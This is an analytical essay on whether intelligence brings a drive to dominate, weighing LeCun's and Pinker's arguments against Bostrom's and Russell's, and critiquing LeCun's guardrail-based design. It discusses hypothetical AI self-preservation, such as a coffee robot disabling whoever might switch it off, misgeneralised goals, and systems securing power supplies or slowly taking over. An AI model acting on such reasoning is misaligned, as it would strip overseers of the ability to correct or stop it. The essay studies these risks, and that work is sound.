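# Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate? The argument and its use in defending open-weight AI

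## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a highly intelligent machine would try to gain power over people. They often debate this using the example of an imaginary robot whose only job is to fetch coffee. One side holds that the robot has no reason to want power, because nobody built that desire into it and intelligence does not produce one. The other side holds that the robot has a reason to keep people from switching it off, even if nobody built one in, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off.

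Researchers debated this question on Facebook in 2019. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, posted *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador for Scientific American. LeCun and Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two evolved together in primates. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied with the example of the coffee robot. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, asked LeCun to respond to Russell's point and later summed up the arguments on both sides. The transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, still represents the disagreement fairly.

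Bengio has since helped to set up LawZero, a research organisation that works on safer AI designs, and told Fortune (2026) that he is now very confident that developers can build systems without hidden goals. LeCun is calm about AI even though he expects machines to match people in every domain eventually, as he told the technologist James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (2026).

The dispute matters for policy because it bears on who should be able to hold a copy of a powerful AI model. LeCun is a leading advocate of letting everyone have one. In a 2024 interview with TIME, he defended the model releases of Meta, Facebook's parent company. In the same interview he dismissed the idea of AI taking control, arguing in part that people set its goals. On this view, a released model is a tool, and its dangers come from the people who build and use it.

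### What a release hands over

A current AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can then run the model.

Developers can keep that copy to themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access that begins with models no outsider can use. Further along are models that people use through an app, and models that other companies' programs can send requests to over the internet. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, without giving them the weights. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call these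 models "open source", but most come without the training data or training code, and Llama's licence restricts what users may do.

Users who have the weights on their own machines can run the model without connecting to its developer. They can also study its inner workings, retrain it and share copies. A hospital can use the model without sending patient records to an outside company, and speakers of a language that large developers neglect can adapt it to their needs.

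The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it. Hosting sites can take the model down, which puts off casual users, but anyone who saved a copy still has it. The developer also cannot see what people do with their copies or trace abuse back to its source. When a flaw turns up in a closed model, the company can fix it for every customer at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases one-directional because a company can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. They add that the largest open-weight models need so much hardware and expertise to run and retrain that the danger of deliberate abuse lies mainly with well-resourced groups.

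### Agents, goals and power

The argument about the coffee robot turns on a few ordinary words that researchers use in a narrow sense.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A system that chooses actions over several steps in order to bring about some result | A wedding planner books a hall, loses it and finds another |
| Objective | The quantity a system's designers build or train it to maximise or minimise | A satnav minimises minutes of driving |
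| Final goal | Something an agent pursues for its own sake | A hiker wants to see the view from the summit |
| Instrumental goal | Something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal | The hiker buys a map |
| Power | The ability to achieve a wide range of goals | Savings help whether their owner later wants a holiday or a lawyer |
| Guardrail | A constraint or cost meant to keep a system from harmful actions while it pursues its task | A speed limiter lets a van finish its round, but never above 60 miles an hour |

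A language model that only answers questions is barely an agent. It becomes one, or part of one, when someone wraps it in software that lets it act. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) describes the usual setup, in which a user states an objective in plain language, the model makes a plan, and the software carries it out and reports the results so that the model can revise the plan. Anyone who has downloaded a model can add this software, so the developer does not have final control over whether the model will work as an agent.

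An objective is also easy to mistake for a final goal. Designers choose the objective, but training may leave the system pursuing something else. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Going to that spot had earned full marks throughout training, so researchers could not tell from the scores that the agent was pursuing the spot rather than the coin.

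The distinction between final and instrumental goals matters most for the question of power. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, pointed out that a machine could place no value on its own survival and still act to survive, because surviving helps it achieve whatever it does value. He used the term instrumental convergence for the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to share certain instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Stephen Omohundro, whose earlier papers Bostrom credits, had written of "drives". Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests an urge of the kind people feel and sometimes resist. Most adults file a tax return to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, but nobody would say they have a drive to file. Safety researchers worry about machines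 that would seek power for a similar reason, as a means to their other goals.

### Misuse and loss of control

People who object to releasing a model may have either of two quite different harms in mind. Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system for a harmful purpose, such as a fraudster who downloads a model, trains away its refusals and sets it to writing fake bank emails. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. (Some writers also use the phrase for a society that slowly hands its decisions to machines. That is a separate worry, and the dispute about drives has little to do with it.)

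Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control. AI systems would need the capabilities to undermine human control and a propensity to do so, and people would have to deploy them where they had the opportunity. Experts disagree about all three. The claim that intelligence as such brings no desire for power, dominance or survival (the no-drive claim) concerns only the propensity. It therefore bears on loss of control but not on misuse, in which someone such as a fraudster supplies the harmful purpose and can use a model that has no wants.

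In Scientific American, LeCun and Zador listed weaponisation by bad actors among the real risks of AI. When TIME's interviewer raised misuse, LeCun answered that well-meaning people should keep progress fast and open so that their systems stay ahead of the bad ones. This is a claim about a race between attackers and defenders, and facts about machines' motives would not settle whether it is right.

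A person might deliberately tell an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that AI ought to be free. This would begin as misuse and could end as loss of control, without the system needing any drive of its own. Bengio raised a version of this in the 2019 debate, when he asked how anyone could guarantee that no single human would act stupidly or greedily and let a dangerous system loose.

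The distinction already shapes practical guidance. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that itself releases models openly. The framework covers misuse and accidents but deliberately omits loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse than closed release does. They say they will add the risk if such evidence appears. A reader who accepts the framework could still find good reasons in it to withhold a particular model, and none of them would depend on what machines want.

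### Three claims that are easy to run together

Much of the confusion in the dispute comes from treating the following as a single claim:

1. Intelligence does not by itself produce a desire for power.
2. AI systems will not in practice seek power.
3. Designers can reliably choose what a system aims at.

In an interview with TIME, LeCun said within a few sentences that the desire to dominate has no correlation with intelligence, that AI systems "will be subservient to us", and that "We set their goals". A person could consistently believe the first claim and reject the other two.

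Almost nobody in this dispute thinks that intelligence by itself produces a desire for power. Safety researchers call the underlying idea the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom put forward in the same paper as instrumental convergence. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. For example, a highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

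Bostrom finds support for the thesis in David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact without acquiring a new final goal. But Bostrom argues that the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view, because even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override them.

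Zador and LeCun, on the other side of the dispute from Bostrom, reach nearly the same conclusion. They wrote that intelligence supplies "merely the means" to a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. They find this reassuring, while Bostrom takes it as a warning, because if intelligence brings no lust for power, it brings no kindness or restraint either. Both readings go beyond the thesis, which is about which kinds of agent are possible, not which kinds people will build. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not make it easy, in practice, to give a superintelligent machine a goal of one's choosing.

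So the remaining disagreement is about whether AI systems will seek power in practice, and whether designers can reliably choose what those systems aim at. Russell accepts everything LeCun says about drives. In the 2019 debate, he said his coffee robot has "No hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions", yet it still disables the person who might switch it off. LeCun replied, among other things, that only a very foolish designer would build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. LeCun's confidence that AI will not seek power therefore depends in good part on his confidence in designers.

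Some philosophers doubt the prediction of power-seeking for reasons that don't depend on what designers do, and Tarsney cites two of them. Gallow accepts that certain instrumental goals are widely shared but does not count power among them. Thorstad argues that the mathematical results people cite for the prediction do not establish it. Tarsney himself thinks the idea contains some truth but may predict less than its supporters hope. He is undecided about what he calls alignment difficulty, the separate claim that it is hard to give an artificial agent the values we want it to have, or at least hard to be sure we have done so before putting it to work.

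Summing up the exchange in 2019, Bengio thought it was essentially about whether people can handle the gap between the goals they intend and the goals their machines end up with. He was not sure they can, but thought it reasonable to hope so. He also suspected that the participants disagreed partly about how much risk to accept, and that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of closing the gap, while Russell would not, because humanity's existence is at stake.

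## The case that intelligence brings no desire for power

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, argued before LeCun did that intelligence brings no desire for power. In 2015, when the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think, Pinker replied that people who fear an AI takeover misunderstand what intelligence is. Zador and LeCun made a similar case in 2019, with more emphasis on evolution. LeCun kept restating it in posts and interviews, and by 2024 he had added new examples and, in places, changed the claim.

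### Thinking and wanting

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, starts from the computational theory of mind, which holds that beliefs are a kind of information, thinking is a kind of computation, and motivation is a kind of feedback and control. He explained the difference between thinking and motivation more fully in a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. A system has a purpose when it acts to close the gap between how things are and some goal state. By that standard a thermostat has a purpose, even though it hardly thinks. A weather-forecasting program does an enormous amount of calculation but does not act to reach any goal state.

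Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means of reaching a goal, so the goal has to come from somewhere else. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. In his view, people who imagine a brilliant robot deposing its masters assume a motive without noticing, which he calls "a parochial alpha-male psychology". He accepts that history contains megalomaniacs, but he attributes them to natural selection acting on testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. He also finds it revealing that so few people who predict doom expect AI to develop "along female lines", very good at solving problems but with no wish to dominate anybody. The remark is partly a tease, and Pinker offers no figures, but the underlying argument is that if intelligence itself produced the urge to dominate, men and women ought to have it equally.

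Pinker made the case again in 2018 in *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now* published in Popular Science. He pointed out that jet planes fly better than eagles, yet nobody expects them to start carrying off cattle. He also argued that a designed machine could just as easily think like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. But like Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the shmoo example shows only that intelligence without a desire for power is possible.

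Pinker's reassurance in 2015 relied partly on his belief that AI was advancing so slowly that engineers would have plenty of time to add safeguards. AI has since advanced much faster than he expected. But his distinction between thinking and wanting, which is the part of his case that LeCun shares, does not depend on the pace of progress.

Pinker is right to distinguish the ability to achieve goals from having them, but the distinction settles less than he suggests. Few customers would pay for a machine that pursued no goals, however capable it was. People who build agents give them goals, or train them until they act as if they have them. So the practical question is what goals agents end up with and where those goals come from.

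### The argument from evolution

In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun treated intelligence as one adaptation among many, like horns, sharp claws or the ability to fly. Horns help an animal win fights without making it want to fight. That desire comes from instincts, which natural selection has wired into even the simplest nervous systems. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain rank and rank helped them reproduce, so people now find it hard to imagine a high intelligence that does not want to be in charge. AI systems have no such ancestors and never needed a survival instinct, so Zador and LeCun conclude that an AI's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

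With two remarks that LeCun later made to TIME, which supply the fifth step below, the whole argument runs like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. A desire to dominate is a goal. A system that has one must therefore have got it from something other than its intelligence.
3. Animals that have the desire got it from natural selection, because it helped their ancestors to survive or reproduce.
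4. AI systems have not gone through natural selection. They get their goals from the people who build them.
5. Those people have no good reason to build in a desire to dominate. It would be stupid, and nobody would buy the product.
6. So AI systems will not desire to dominate, however intelligent they become.

Steps 1 and 2 are Pinker's conceptual point, and steps 3 and 4 give the evolutionary explanation. LeCun often adds that the smartest people do not rule and do not want to. The argument does not need this observation, but he uses it so often that many readers probably take it for the main evidence.

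Natural selection is the best-known cause of a desire to dominate, and its absence in computers gives the argument some support. An animal with such a drive has to recognise rivals, keep track of who outranks whom and find winning rewarding. A computer is unlikely to acquire these traits by chance. But the drive could have other causes. Language models learn from vast amounts of text by people, many of whom have the drive, so a model might pick it up by imitation. Training can also leave a system with a goal that nobody chose, as happened with the coin-collecting agent. Step 4 leaves out both possibilities when it moves from "no natural selection" to "goals from the builders".

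The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because it rules out power only as a final goal. Russell's coffee robot is consistent with step 6 but would still resist being switched off. Zador and LeCun made a much stronger claim than step 6, one that no fact about evolution could establish. They wrote that even if armies of superintelligent robots fought a third world war, the robots would remain under human command.

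### From no drive to a drive to submit

LeCun's best-known restatement is a 2023 social media post, which The Decoder reported in *'Apex species'*. He expected humans to remain the "apex species" even after AI had surpassed them, because in his view the apex species is the one that sets the agenda. He argued that designers would not build AI to compete with people for the same resources or to put its own survival first. He compared a future AI system to a staff member who is far cleverer than the boss but does not want the boss's job.

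In another post, which Futurism covered, LeCun went further than the 2019 article. He wrote that evolution has given people drives for both dominance and submission, and that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". In 2019 he and Zador had argued that machines would lack a drive to dominate because nothing had put it there, but now he was predicting that people would build in a drive to submit. Leaving out a drive to dominate takes no effort, at least if training does not produce one, whereas somebody has to engineer a drive to submit and get it right. LeCun has a design in mind for this, and his prediction depends on how well that design works.

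The comparison with staff has a similar weakness. LeCun is right that presidents, generals and company bosses routinely lead people who are smarter than they are. But human advisers hold back partly because they have salaries and reputations to lose, the law protects their boss, and a failed coup is dangerous. An AI system might have none of these reasons. LeCun also said only that most staff members have no desire to take the leader's place, so a leader still has to worry about any who do.

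### Elephants and orangutans

If intelligence does not produce the drive to dominate, some animals should have one without the other. Zador and LeCun suggested that people would find the link less obvious if they had evolved from elephants or orangutans, which are among the most intelligent animals. They cited no studies for their claims about these animals, but the claims are specific enough to compare.

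| Animal | How it lives | How it competes |
|---|---|---|
| Female Asian elephants | In tightly cooperative groups | No clear dominance hierarchy |
| Male elephants | In looser groups | Frequent fights for dominance, since only the strongest can mate |
| Female orangutans | Largely alone | Do not seek dominance |
| Male orangutans | Largely alone | Occasional fights over females |

Males and females of the same species presumably have much the same intelligence, yet in both species they compete very differently, so something other than intelligence must explain the difference. Hens are not considered highly intelligent, but they keep a strict pecking order. LeCun similarly noted in the "apex species" post that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have drives to dominate much like ours.

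The animal evidence gives less support to LeCun's account of where the drive comes from. He told TIME that orangutans have no drive to dominate because they are not social and so have no use for it. But he and Zador had written that male orangutans sometimes fight for access to females, and that female elephants, the most sociable animals in the table, have no clear hierarchy. Competition for mates explains this pattern better than social life does, and they leaned toward that explanation in their 2019 article when they linked dominance to testosterone.

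The two explanations may lead to the same conclusion for a machine, which has no mates, hormones or troop. They would lead to different conclusions for AI systems that work in groups. If social life were enough to produce a drive to dominate, one could reasonably ask whether teams of AI agents might develop it. There is little reason to ask this if the drive comes from competition for mates.

### Do the smartest people hold power?

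LeCun has made his point about people in several ways. In 2019 he and Zador wrote that those who seek power "are rarely the smartest among us". In the TIME interview, he denied any correlation between intelligence and the desire to dominate, and said that the smartest people do not want to dominate others and are not the ones in charge in international politics. Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* quotes him telling the Financial Times that if the smartest humans wanted to dominate, Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful.

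Some of these statements are about who has power and others about who wants it. Researchers have good data on who has it. *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 separate samples from 96 sources and found a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That figure includes a correction because many samples contain people of fairly similar intelligence, which hides part of the relationship. Without the correction, it is 0.21. Either way, intelligence accounts for well under a tenth of the variation in leadership.

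Sweden and Finland have better data than scattered samples. Both countries made military service compulsory for men and tested almost all conscripts at about 18, before they had run for office or managed a company. Several teams have matched those scores to the men's later careers.

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the Swedish scores to records of everyone who ran for municipal or national office between 1982 and 2010. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the scores of 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom became chief executives. *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection* (Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues, 2025) studied candidates in six Finnish local elections and included intelligence scores for nearly 8,700 winners, counting a man once for each election he won.

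| Group | Intelligence at about 18, compared with other men | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish local councillors | 0.38 standard deviations above average in verbal reasoning, 0.32 in arithmetic, 0.08 in visuospatial reasoning | Jokela and colleagues |
| Swedish mayors | 0.68 standard deviations above average | Dal Bó and colleagues |
| Swedish members of parliament | 0.84 standard deviations above average | Dal Bó and colleagues |
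| Chief executives of large Swedish companies | The median executive is in the top 17 per cent | Adams and colleagues |

A standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. On a normal curve, a man 0.84 standard deviations above average outscores about four men in five.

LeCun is right that the very smartest people are seldom in charge. Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with several professions and found the highest intelligence scores among medical doctors. Academic economists and political scientists came next, but had some of the lowest scores for leadership potential. Fewer than a fifth of the large-company executives were in the top 5 per cent for intelligence. The best predictor of becoming a chief executive was an interview score for qualities such as initiative, persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Even a strong combination of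 intelligence, interview score and height came nowhere near guaranteeing the job. For every large-company executive, Adams and colleagues counted more than a hundred managers who had a better combination than the median such executive but never got such a job in the seven years they studied.

But LeCun is wrong if he means that intelligence and power are unrelated. Men in the top 4 per cent for intelligence held 17 per cent of the top jobs at large companies, about four times their share. In Swedish politics, the average score rose at each step from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Family advantage does not explain most of this, because the gap between elected politicians and their own siblings was 70 per cent as large as the gap between those politicians and the population. The conscript tests covered only men, but Dal Bó and colleagues found at least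 as strong a pattern among female politicians, using a rougher measure of ability based on earnings.

### Holding power and wanting it

None of these figures shows that intelligent people want power more than others do. To reach high office, a person usually has to want it, be good at getting it and persuade other people to hand it over. Intelligence might help with the second and third but have no effect on the first. Clever people would then be over-represented in parliament even if they were no more ambitious than anyone else. They could even be less ambitious on average, as long as the few who tried usually succeeded.

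Knüpfer and his colleagues suggested that many of the smartest people may not want to be a chief executive because of the pressure and uncertainty, Science Norway reported. LeCun told TIME that he is one of many people who are good at solving problems and have no desire to be anyone's boss.

The example of Einstein also confuses having power with wanting it. LeCun reasons that Einstein had no power and so cannot have wanted it, but that follows only if someone as intelligent as Einstein would have gained power had he tried. LeCun therefore has to assume that great intelligence is an effective means of gaining power, which is a large part of what worries safety researchers. Einstein's refusal of the presidency of Israel in 1952 would have been better evidence that he didn't want power, though the post was largely ceremonial.

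Gizmodo objected that LeCun had overlooked Einstein's worldwide celebrity. Psychologists who study status would say that Einstein had prestige but not dominance. People gain dominance through force or threats, which make others defer out of fear, whereas they gain prestige by being good at something, and others choose to defer to them. Elections and company boards mostly reward prestige, or at least the appearance of it. That may be one reason Judge and colleagues found that leadership was linked more strongly to how intelligent people seemed to others than to how they scored on written tests. An AI system could gain a good deal of influence through prestige, because people trusted its answers, without any urge to dominate.

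Jokela and colleagues come closest to measuring the wish for power itself. The Finnish army gave conscripts a personality test that included a scale for leadership motivation, or how much a man liked to take charge in groups and influence other people. Men who later ran for a local council and lost had scored 0.33 standard deviations above average on this scale, and men who won had scored 0.43 above. When Jokela and colleagues considered all the traits together, leadership motivation and dutifulness best predicted who would run. Dutifulness covers things like returning the extra money when a shop gives too much change.

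They also report that the abilities and favourable personality traits in their data, including leadership motivation, are mostly positively correlated, though not always strongly. LeCun's claim of no correlation at all therefore looks too strong, at least for the milder wish to lead, but it may still hold for the wish to dominate. Finnish councillors keep their ordinary jobs and earn little from politics, and candidates this dutiful are not obviously hungry for power. Testing LeCun's claim would require measuring how much people across the whole range of intelligence enjoy controlling others.

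LeCun's argument would lose very little without the observation about people. If clever people turned out to be more power-hungry, he could say that evolution had linked the two traits in humans, which is roughly what Pinker believes. If they turned out to be less power-hungry, that finding about human brains would be no guide to a machine that works differently.

### The people with the urge to dominate

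When Billy Perrigo interviewed LeCun for TIME, LeCun said that the smartest people don't want to dominate. Perrigo replied that the people with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. LeCun repeated that the desire has no correlation with intelligence, and Perrigo answered, "But it is correlated with domination." Perrigo later wrote in his newsletter that he was agnostic about whether AI threatens human existence, but expected strange things to happen as companies trained systems with 10 or 100 times more computing power.

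LeCun was describing what intelligent beings are usually like, whereas Perrigo's point was about which of them win. Even if only one person in a thousand longs to rule, such people could end up making up most of a government if that desire helps them gain office. The Finnish figures give this some support, because men who liked to take charge at 18 were more likely to stand for election years later. Once they were on the ballot, though, energy and dutifulness seem to have mattered more. Applied to AI, Perrigo's point is that it would not be enough for most systems to lack a drive to dominate.

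LeCun's natural answer is that competition can only select for a desire that some competitors already have. People differ in their desire to dominate because evolution gave some of them more of it than others. If no AI system has the desire, there is no power-hungry minority to rise to the top. This is a good answer as long as the systems that careless or malicious people build also lack the desire.

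Perrigo then asked what would happen if a human with an urge to dominate programmed the same goal into an AI. LeCun answered that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and that smarter, well-behaved systems would take down the bad ones, as police and armies do. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons anyway. When Perrigo asked whether that was going well, LeCun said that guns are a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI is.

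By this point LeCun had allowed that badly behaved systems might exist, "either by bad design or deliberately", and was counting on better systems to defeat them, as he had in his answer about misuse. He was no longer relying on the claim that intelligence brings no drive to dominate.

### Humans and other species

Perrigo made another objection, which LeCun did not directly answer. LeCun had said that orangutans have no drive to dominate because they are not social, and Perrigo replied, "That's why humans are the dominant species, not orangutans." Others put the point in terms of intelligence. However intelligence relates to power among individual people, humans as a species use their intelligence to control the fate of nearly every other large animal. Orangutans survive only where people let them, even though an adult male is much stronger than a man.

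The conscript studies cannot settle this, because they compare people with people. The difference in intelligence between an average Swede and a member of parliament is tiny compared with the difference between a human and an orangutan, and a large difference might have effects that small ones do not.

In 2018, Pinker described the argument that a superintelligent AI would domesticate or exterminate us, as humans have done to less intelligent animals. He answered that humans did this because they had the motives for it. Natural selection is competitive, and the reasoning it produced in our species "comes bundled" with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources. A designed system need not have those goals. This is a convincing reply to the claim that an AI would dominate us simply because it was more intelligent.

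Pinker also argued that intelligence alone is not enough to seize power. He quoted the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagined a superintelligent AI that could design a faster chip instantly but would still need factories, imported materials, time and a lot of energy to make it. Without human cooperation, Pinker concluded, such a system would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". This is a strong objection to stories in which a machine takes over the world minutes after being turned on. It is weaker against a slower takeover, because people do cooperate with AI agents, connecting them to software, accounts and equipment to make them useful.

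The orangutans also raise a difficulty for Pinker's reply about motives. People who clear forest in Borneo to plant oil palms harm the apes that live there because they want to sell palm oil, not because they want to outrank the apes. Much of the harm that humans do to other species is like this, and a drive to dominate explains very little of it. Pinker could answer that the planters are still amassing resources, which he counts among the goals that humans evolved to have and that a machine could easily lack. Bostrom, however, thinks that almost any goal would give a machine a reason to pursue resources.

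## The case that safe objectives and guardrails can be designed in

If almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources, as Bostrom thinks, then designers cannot make it safe just by leaving out a drive to dominate. They also have to keep it from doing its job in harmful ways. LeCun believes they can do this with a design he calls objective-driven AI. The system plans its actions to minimise explicit objective functions. Task objectives measure how far it is from finishing its job, and guardrail objectives penalise harm along the way.

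### How the system chooses its actions

LeCun set out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper with no experiments. He gave guardrails a larger role in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides for a lecture at Harvard.

A perception module estimates the current state of the world from camera images and other signals. A world model, which the system learns largely by observation, predicts how that state would change if the system took a given action. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, which LeCun describes as the agent's level of "discomfort". A planner then looks for the actions with the lowest total cost.

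Part of the cost module is hard-wired, so learning cannot change it. The other part, the critic, learns to predict the costs the hard-wired part will produce later, so the system doesn't have to simulate everything far ahead. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes on the design, compares the hard-wired part to basic needs such as hunger, and changes in the critic to the influence of culture and other people.

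When the system plans, it goes through these steps:

1. The perception module estimates the present state, s₀.
2. The planner proposes a series of actions, a₀ to aₙ₋₁.
3. The world model predicts each state from the one before: sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ).
4. The cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states.
5. The planner adjusts the actions and repeats steps 2 to 4 until it finds a series with a low total.
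6. The system carries out the first action or two, looks at the world again and makes a new plan.

If K is the task cost and G the guardrail cost, the planner chooses the actions that minimise

K(sₙ) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(sₙ)

The task objective applies to the final state, while the guardrail objective applies to every state on the way there, so a good result does not excuse harm done in reaching it.

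Suppose a household robot has to take a cup of hot tea to a grandmother in the living room, and a toddler is sitting on the rug between them. The task cost is one point for every second the delivery takes, or 100 points if the tea never arrives. The only guardrail charges 500 points for carrying hot liquid within a metre of a child. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
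|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Walk straight past the toddler | 10 | 500 | 510 |
| Go round the sofa | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The robot goes round the sofa, although nobody programmed that route. If a box blocks the way, it stays in the kitchen, because a cost of 100 is lower than a cost of 510. An engineer can find out why by looking at the costs, which is much easier than working it out from the billions of weights in a language model.

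LeCun points out that engineers have chosen actions this way since the 1950s, under the name model-predictive control. But they usually wrote the model and the costs by hand. LeCun's system would learn its world model and some of its costs, and most objections to his design concern these learned parts.

### When the task outbids the guardrail

One objection applies even if the system learns everything correctly. The guardrail in the example is a penalty, and a large enough penalty for failing the task can outweigh it. Suppose the box is still blocking the sofa route and the owner says the tea is urgent, which raises the penalty for not delivering it from 100 points to 1,000. The robot will now carry hot tea past the toddler, because the penalty for that route is only 510 points.

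In the 2022 paper, the total cost is a weighted sum, and a module called the configurator can change the weights to suit the task. LeCun warned that complicated adjustments to the hard-wired costs could make the guardrail terms difficult to control, and he preferred to leave flexible adjustment to the critic.

A designer can avoid the problem by making the guardrail a strict limit instead of a penalty to be weighed against the task. The planner would then minimise the task objective while considering only plans that never break the guardrail, so it would not choose to go past the toddler however urgent the task was. LeCun seems to have moved towards this view, since by 2026 he was writing that the system "must" abide by its guardrails.

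A limit works well when predictions are certain, but a robot can't be certain where a toddler will move. If it may act only when it is certain to stay a metre away, it might never leave the kitchen while the child is awake. So somebody has to choose an acceptable risk, and a limit the robot "must abide" by becomes, in practice, one it will rarely break. If the limit were one violation in 10,000 trips, a million robots making ten trips a day could meet it and still pass too close to a child 1,000 times a day. People accept comparable risks from cars and medicines, so this is no reason to reject the design.

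### Harms that nobody listed

A guardrail also covers only the harms that somebody thought to specify. The robot could save two seconds by leaving the tea on a low table instead of waiting for the grandmother to take it. That would lower the total from 15 to 13, so the robot leaves the cup where the toddler can reach it. The guardrail covers carrying hot liquid near a child, but not leaving it there. A better world model would not help, because even if it predicted the burn perfectly, the burn would add nothing to the total.

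LeCun could answer that a designer should use a broader guardrail. He suggested in 2022 that a robot's hard-wired costs might make human pain unpleasant to it, much as empathy does in social animals, and such a cost would cover the burn. But nobody knows how to write an exact rule for pain, as a programmer can for distance from a child. A system would have to learn to recognise pain from examples, and it might learn something slightly different. A sensible designer would combine narrow guardrails, which leave gaps, with broad ones, which the system may learn incorrectly. This would reduce the risk but not remove it.

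### Errors that the planner finds

The world model will sometimes be wrong, and planning tends to make its errors matter more. Suppose the robot's planner compares 1,000 slightly different ways of walking past the toddler. The world model correctly predicts a close pass for 999 of them, but for one it wrongly predicts that the toddler will crawl away in time. That plan appears to cost only 10 points, less than the 15 for going round the sofa, so the planner picks it. A planner that searches for the lowest predicted cost will often find a plan whose cost the model has underestimated, and the more plans it compares, the more likely this becomes.

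LeCun has two good replies. The planner can prepare for the worst case instead of the most likely one, which here means allowing for the possibility that the toddler stays put. And because the robot makes a new plan after every action or two, it can stop when it detects that the toddler has not moved. But worst-case planning helps only with outcomes that the world model includes as possible, and replanning helps only if the first action did no lasting harm. In his slides, LeCun listed planning with inaccurate world models, and preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain, among the problems still to solve.

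The 2022 paper also describes a shortcut that weakens the claim of safety by construction. Careful planning is slow, so the system can train a faster module to copy the planner's decisions. This module acts directly, without using the world model or the costs, so nothing checks its actions against the guardrails. A designer could have the planner check each action first, but that would give up some of the shortcut's speed.

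### What goes into the cost module

The most detailed critique of LeCun's design is *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) by Steven Byrnes, who researches full-time how to give such systems safe motives. Byrnes argued that the whole case for safety depends on the hard-wired costs, and that LeCun had described them in only a few sentences.

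LeCun doubts that AI will have a survival instinct, so the costs he did describe are surprising. His examples for a robot include pain, "instinctive fears" and low energy reserves. He also suggests that a robot might find it rewarding to influence its surroundings or experience new situations. Meta AI's own summary of the paper, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, gives damage to the agent as an example of an immediate cost.

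Byrnes argued that such costs would give a capable system reasons to seek power. If a low battery counts as a cost and people might refuse to recharge the system, it can lower its expected costs by making sure it can recharge itself. If boredom counts as a cost, the system has a reason to want access to new things without asking. Byrnes thought that leaving these costs out would not remove the problem, because curiosity may be necessary for learning, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell also create reasons to seek power.

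This risk depends partly on how far ahead the system plans. A robot that plans only the next minute has little reason to control its power supply. But LeCun wants systems that can plan at several levels, such as a trip from New York to Paris that begins with standing up in an office, and eventually assistants that are at least as intelligent as humans. Such systems would make long plans, and a secure power supply could be quite useful for carrying them out.

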